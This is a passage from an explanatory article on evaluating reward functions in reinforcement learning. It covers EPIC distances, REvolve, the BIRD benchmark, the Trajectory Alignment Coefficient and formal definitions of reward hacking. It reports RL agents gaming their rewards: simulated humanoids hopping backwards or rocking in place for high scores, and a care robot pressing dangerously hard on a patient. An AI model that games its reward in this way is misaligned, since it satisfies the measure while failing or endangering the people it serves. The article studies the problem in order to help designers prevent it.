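The choice of transitions could explain much of this. All 1,024 came from a policy that could already do the task, and Gleave and colleagues warn against such narrow samples. An untrained arm spends its time far from the object, and the reward in those states largely determines whether it learns to reach the object. Two rewards might be very similar around a successful grasp but completely different elsewhere. The canonical form also used only 128 samples, compared with 32,768 in the original experiments, so the distances may be noisy.

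The reference reward may be part of the problem. On the arm tasks, the benchmark score is the share of episodes that succeed, while the reference is a detailed formula with terms for reaching, grasping and placing. A different formula may teach the task just as well. The same study found that policies can exploit some reference rewards, though it showed this on humanoid tasks that were not part of the distance measurement.

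The metric also has limits here. EPIC's theory concerns the best policies, but the researchers used early stopping based on the benchmark score, so the agents may not have reached them. The agents' scores may therefore also reflect how fast they learned from each reward. The reference reward for the simulated one-legged hopper includes a survival bonus. This bonus is nearly constant for a policy that rarely falls, so leaving it out of a generated reward would barely change the distance.

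The researchers also compared only the best reward from each round, which excluded most of the clear failures. In the maze, distances ranged from 0.03 to 0.93, and the evidence for EPIC came from the contrast between the extremes. When all the rewards are moderately close to the reference and fairly successful, even a sound measure could show almost no correlation.

The result is consistent with the regret bound, which allows a distant reward to work well and guarantees little when coverage is poor. But it is evidence against using EPIC with expert data to choose between plausible rewards. Repeating the measurement with transitions from random and half-trained policies would take little extra work, because it needs no new training on the generated rewards. If the correlation stayed near zero, the narrow sample of expert transitions could no longer be the main explanation.

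## Judging reward functions by the behaviour they produce

Reward distances do not reliably predict which of two plausible reward functions will produce the better agent, so a designer usually has to train an agent on each and compare the agents' behaviour. The agents' returns do not help with this comparison because each reward function has its own scale.

For example, suppose one agent trains on the average of DeepMind's four cart-pole factors and leaves the pole hanging under a motionless cart. It earns 0.75 per step, or 750 per episode. Another agent trains on the product of the factors, keeps the pole up and scores 0.9 on each. It earns only 0.9⁴ per step, or about 656 per episode, although it does the task and the first agent doesn't.

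*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) separates the reward, which the agent maximises, from the fitness, which measures how well the trained policy does what the designer wants. The quality of a reward function is the average fitness of the policies trained with it. That average also depends on the learning algorithm, the environment and the length of training, so a fair comparison has to hold these fixed.

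### Tuning by hand

Designers have often been less systematic. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined ten papers on self-driving cars. Eight of the research teams explained how they had arrived at their reward, and all eight had adjusted it by trial and error until the agent drove acceptably. Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and step length, although each of these can change which policy is best.

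In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched experts design rewards in a controlled study. The experts overfitted their rewards to the particular learning algorithm or settings they used while tuning. They also tended to judge how good each state and action was on its own, whereas a learning algorithm maximises the total reward.

The study's task, a small grid world called Hungry-Thirsty, shows why this matters. The agent should stay fed for as many steps as possible. It has to eat on every step to stay fed, it can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step. Suppose a designer gives a reward of 1 for a step when the agent is fed, 0.8 when it is hungry but not thirsty, and 0 when it is both. These rewards seem to rank the outcomes sensibly.

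If food and water are six moves apart, an agent that goes back and forth between them might spend 10 of every 23 steps fed, 7 only hungry, and 6 both hungry and thirsty. Its average reward is 0.68 per step. An agent that stays at the water, never eats, and is thirsty on one step in ten gets a higher average of 0.72.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison of reward functions first requires equal training budgets, because a reward that gets more attempts has more chances to produce a good policy. The choice of learning algorithm also affects the comparison. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* deliberately uses a modest algorithm for its robot-arm tasks, because a stronger one solves several of them under almost any reasonable reward, which hides the differences between rewards.

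Other training conditions can matter as much as the reward, so a designer who sees a controller fail might wrongly blame the reward. In *Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking*, van Marum, Shrestha and colleagues (2024) built a device that pulls a real humanoid robot with a set force for a set time. Their first controller fell in some of these tests, and sometimes survived a stronger pull but not a weaker one. They kept the same reward but retrained with longer commands and with pushes that resembled the tests. The new controller passed every test.

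Each reward also needs several training runs with different random seeds. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, train five agents per reward, take five saved policies from each and run every policy for five episodes. This gives 125 episodes, but policies from one training run resemble each other, so the sample is closer to five independent results than to 125. Limited computing time often forces researchers to use fewer runs. Hazra and colleagues used only two seeds because a single round of their search in a driving simulator occupied 16 graphics cards for about 50 hours.

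A designer can also vary the algorithm to guard against overfitting. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, evaluated rewards for Hungry-Thirsty with three algorithms, 18 settings per algorithm and ten seeds per setting. This requires 540 training runs per reward, which is practical only on a small grid.

Reward functions should be compared using measures that are independent of the rewards themselves. For their humanoid, van Marum and colleagues measured falls, drift while turning, walking speed and energy use. When commanded to walk at 1 m/s, a controller trained with a reward term for single-foot contact averaged 1.13 m/s, one trained to follow a stepping clock averaged 1.04 m/s, and the manufacturer's own averaged 0.74 m/s. The manufacturer's controller was the furthest from the commanded speed but used the least energy per metre, a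 trade-off that a single combined score would have hidden.

Goal success and violations need separate figures. Hazra and colleagues tested their best driving reward in a new simulated environment with heavier traffic. Judged by fitness alone, the trained agent drove almost as well as the human driver, scoring 0.68 to the human's 0.75. But it lasted 135 steps on average, while the human completed all 1,000. Hazra and colleagues suspect that the agent sometimes failed to detect oncoming cars.

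Scoring every agent under every candidate reward, as in the tests of sums and products on simulated robots, can also show that training on one reward got stuck. But if each agent outscores the others on its own reward, deciding which is better requires a measure other than the candidate rewards.

### Comparing systems that write rewards

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* applies much of this protocol to systems in which a language model writes and revises the reward. Its benchmark, BIRD, implements 14 published methods in one framework, so methods that share a feature also share its code.

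The researchers compared six of the methods on 21 simulated tasks. Each search ran for five rounds, with eight rewards per round and one policy trained on each reward. The exception was CARD, which did about a tenth as much training, so its weaker results are poor evidence about its design. REvolve, the method from Hazra and colleagues, did best overall, although a method called RDA beat it on the humanoid tasks. None of the others consistently outperformed the rest.

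Next, the researchers switched 30 design choices on one at a time, on nine tasks with five seeds each. Four of them clearly helped:

- keeping the policy from the point in training where it earned the most under its own reward
- giving the language model a summary of the results
- ranking rewards by task success
- including the last four turns of the conversation in the prompt.

If none of the 30 choices had any effect, 95% intervals would still produce about 0.75 false gains on average. Most of the four gains are therefore probably real, but one could be luck.

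Combining simple choices worked better than the published methods. The researchers tried 24 configurations on four robot-arm tasks and kept the last one, which raised the score by 0.21 over RDA. Picking a winner from 24 attempts tends to exaggerate its advantage, but this version and a close variant also ranked first and second on the tasks not used during development.

Some configurations included a check before training that each reward function scored an expert higher than a random policy. This check rejected none of roughly 600 reward functions. It is evidently too easy to pass, and the differences that matter are between partly competent policies.

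### High scores for strange behaviour

To find out whether high scores meant good behaviour, two of the researchers rated 257 video clips for task completion and naturalness. They didn't know which method had produced each clip, but they knew the purpose of the study.

The humanoid clips came from HumanoidBench's walking and crawling tasks. Of 67 learned policies, 9 exceeded 75% of the benchmark's reward. The raters judged all 9 unnatural, and some flailed wildly. There were only two raters, and they were not impartial because both are also authors, but they hardly differed on these tasks, and 70 of 73 naturalness ratings were at the bottom of the scale. The ratings show that a high score doesn't guarantee a normal gait, but not that a higher score makes a gait stranger, since low-scoring policies looked unnatural too.

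The researchers also wrote two policies by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place. Both earned rewards comparable to those of the learned policies, so the reward itself is at fault, not just the training.

Sferrazza and colleagues define the walking reward as a product of scores for head height, an upright torso, low effort and forward speed. A robot can get full marks on all four while hopping on both feet, because no factor depends on how the legs move. Flailing lowers the reward only slightly, because the effort score never drops below 0.8. The task description defines forward as a fixed direction in the room, which would explain how a robot facing the wrong way can score well.

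The crawling reward is a weighted sum, which counts only while the robot is inside a tunnel:

reward = 0.1 × low effort + 0.25 × body height + 0.25 × body orientation + 0.4 × speed

The table shows both rewards per step for three invented behaviours. Each behaviour is perfect in every respect not mentioned. The rocking robot moves forwards at 1 m/s for half its steps and backwards for the other half.

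| Behaviour | Walking reward | Crawling reward |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the right posture without moving | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| Rocking in place | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Moving at 1 m/s while flailing | at least 0.80 | at least 0.98 |

Rocking increases the return because the robot earns speed reward when it moves forwards and loses nothing extra when it moves back. The bicycle that rode in circles was rewarded in the same way. The product limits this problem better than the sum, but neither formula measures whether the robot makes overall progress. The rating study divides the return by 700, the benchmark's threshold for success. If the study's 75% threshold is on that scale, it equals a return of 525 out of 1,000, which a robot would exceed by holding a crawling posture without moving.

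Designers can sometimes correct unwanted behaviour by adding a missing term to the reward function. When van Marum and colleagues rewarded their humanoid only for following commands, it also learned to hop. They then added a reward for each time step if exactly one foot had been on the ground at some point in the previous 0.2 seconds, and the robot walked. They kept this term constant while the robot stands, because rewarding it for keeping both feet down would have discouraged the recovery steps that prevent a fall.

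In Assistax, a set of simulated care tasks, a robot trained to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The reference reward includes terms for contact force, but a single dangerous step can have little effect on the total over 1,000 steps. A designer would have to report the peak force separately or limit it.

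Watching videos would not reliably reveal this problem either. The raters' judgements of completion had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark score on the robot-arm tasks, but only 0.36 on the care tasks, because a viewer often can't tell whether the tool is touching the patient, let alone how hard. A language model that judged the clips was least accurate on the best policies. Its ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the human raters' differed by about 0.23.

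### Asking a person to rank behaviours

A designer can catch some bad rewards without training anything, by comparing how the reward and a person rank the same examples of behaviour. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which Muslimani and colleagues introduced in 2025, turns this comparison into a number. A trajectory is a record of the states and actions in one episode. For each pair of trajectories that the person has compared, the program checks which has the higher return. The coefficient is

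(P − Q)/√((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

where P is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree, Q the number on which they disagree, X the number tied only under the reward and Y the number tied only for the person. It runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

In their driving example, a successful trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. The comparison also includes a gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash. Its expected return is 9 − 5 = 4, so it ranks above staying parked. A person would probably rather stay parked. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The disagreement disappears if the crash's return is below −90. Including gambles tests how the reward function weighs risk, which ranking only guaranteed outcomes cannot do.

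Unlike EPIC, the coefficient can be computed without a reference reward. The reward's scale doesn't affect it, and neither does potential-based shaping in tasks that never end, as long as the trajectories in each pair start from the same distribution of states.

In the 2025 study, 11 practitioners each chose between pairs of ready-made reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty under three conditions. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% when they saw both the coefficient and a plot of the rankings. Average workload on a seven-point scale fell from 3.19 with the reward functions alone to 1.96 with the coefficient and 1.83 with both the coefficient and the plot.

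The test favoured the coefficient because the "expert" ranking of 12 trajectories came from the same measure that the researchers used to judge the trained agents. Participants could therefore do well by choosing the reward with the higher coefficient. The study shows that the coefficient identified good rewards on a small grid when the ranking was correct. Participants also finished faster with it, but their times don't include the work of producing the ranking.

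In the more realistic 2026 study, another 11 practitioners set the eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to touch down on a pad. One of the researchers had compared 148 pairs of video clips, and participants saw 15 of those pairs. Both groups of participants saw the return of every clip under their current weights, but only one group, of six people, also saw the coefficient.

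Participants who had the coefficient wrote rewards that trained agents to land on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the five participants without it, and their workload was 30% lower. The standard error in the group without the coefficient was also 0.20, which with five people is possible only if one reward worked nearly every time and the other four almost never did. The p-value of 0.042 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give roughly 0.08. The result is encouraging, but one more success in the smaller group could have changed the conclusion. Participants changed the weights 44 times on average with the coefficient and 50 times without it, so it didn't save much labour.

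Muslimani and colleagues then chose the weights automatically by maximising a smooth version of the coefficient. On Lunar Lander this gave 70% success, compared with 50% for the standard way of learning from preferences, but the difference was not statistically significant. The environment's own reward gave 100%. The smooth version largely ignores pairs that the current reward ranks very differently from how the person ranked them. This helps when the person has made a mistake, but it could be harmful if those pairs are the only examples of a rare accident.

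The coefficient has a similar weakness because it weights every pair equally. Twelve trajectories make 66 pairs, so a reward that ranks a fast run that injures someone above a slow, safe one still scores 0.97 if it ranks every other pair correctly. A designer would do better to check the safety-critical pairs individually and require all of them to be right. Even a perfect coefficient covers only the sampled behaviour and doesn't indicate whether an agent can learn from the reward.

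### When a better score can mean worse behaviour

Every method so far tests examples. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a designer could rule out reward hacking altogether. They compare the true reward, which captures what the designer wants, with a proxy that the agent maximises. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

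true return of π < true return of π′, but proxy return of π > proxy return of π′

An agent that moves from π′ to π then improves its score while its behaviour gets worse.

One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If the true value of each room is 1 and the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, because no change in which rooms are cleaned can raise the proxy while lowering the true value. If the proxy counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning those two is worth twice as much. Small differences in value can matter too. A proxy that gives 1 for every room is unhackable when the true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, but not when the kitchen is worth 3, because it still ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

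These robots choose from a short list of options. Skalse and colleagues proved that when an agent may instead use any policy, including ones that choose actions at random, a pair of reward functions is hackable unless both rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same return. This is because a return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state, and the reward function sets the weights. Outside those two exceptions, some change in behaviour raises one sum and lowers the other.

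For instance, suppose the designer values progress and smoothness equally, but the proxy gives smoothness half the weight of progress. A change that adds 0.7 to progress and subtracts 1 from smoothness raises the proxy return by 0.2 but lowers the true return by 0.3. A slightly wrong penalty weight is therefore enough to make a reward hackable if the agent can make such a change.

Replacing a smooth tolerance function with a hard step can change which behaviour the reward favours. Skalse and colleagues give an example of this kind, illustrated here with invented numbers. A position near the edge of the target interval scores 0.4 on the true, smooth curve and 1 on the step. The centre scores 1 on both, and a point outside the interval scores 0.1 on the curve and 0 on the step. An agent that moves to the centre or the outside point with equal probability averages 0.55 on the curve and 0.5 on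 the step. Training on the step would therefore favour staying near the edge, even though the designer prefers the other behaviour.

Considering only policies that already score well on the proxy doesn't avoid the result. Restricting the agent to a finite set of policies does help, because some non-trivial unhackable pair of reward functions then always exists, though it may not be the designer's pair. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards may be best treated as aids to training and not as full specifications of what people want. They also acknowledge that their definition of unhackability is very strict. A pair fails it if any change of policy raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, even if training is unlikely to find that change or it would do little harm.

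*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical definition of a hackable proxy reward, based on a reference policy such as typical human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, as average traffic speed does with short commutes. It is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition to prove that its corrected rewards are not hackable under its theorem's conditions.

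By this standard, a slightly wrong penalty weight is acceptable as long as the robot trained with it still does better than the existing one. A designer can estimate whether it does by comparing both robots on the same measures outside the reward function. But the test is easy to pass if the existing robot performs poorly. And if the true reward is a sum of goal and safety terms, a faster robot can pass while injuring more people than the one it replaces.
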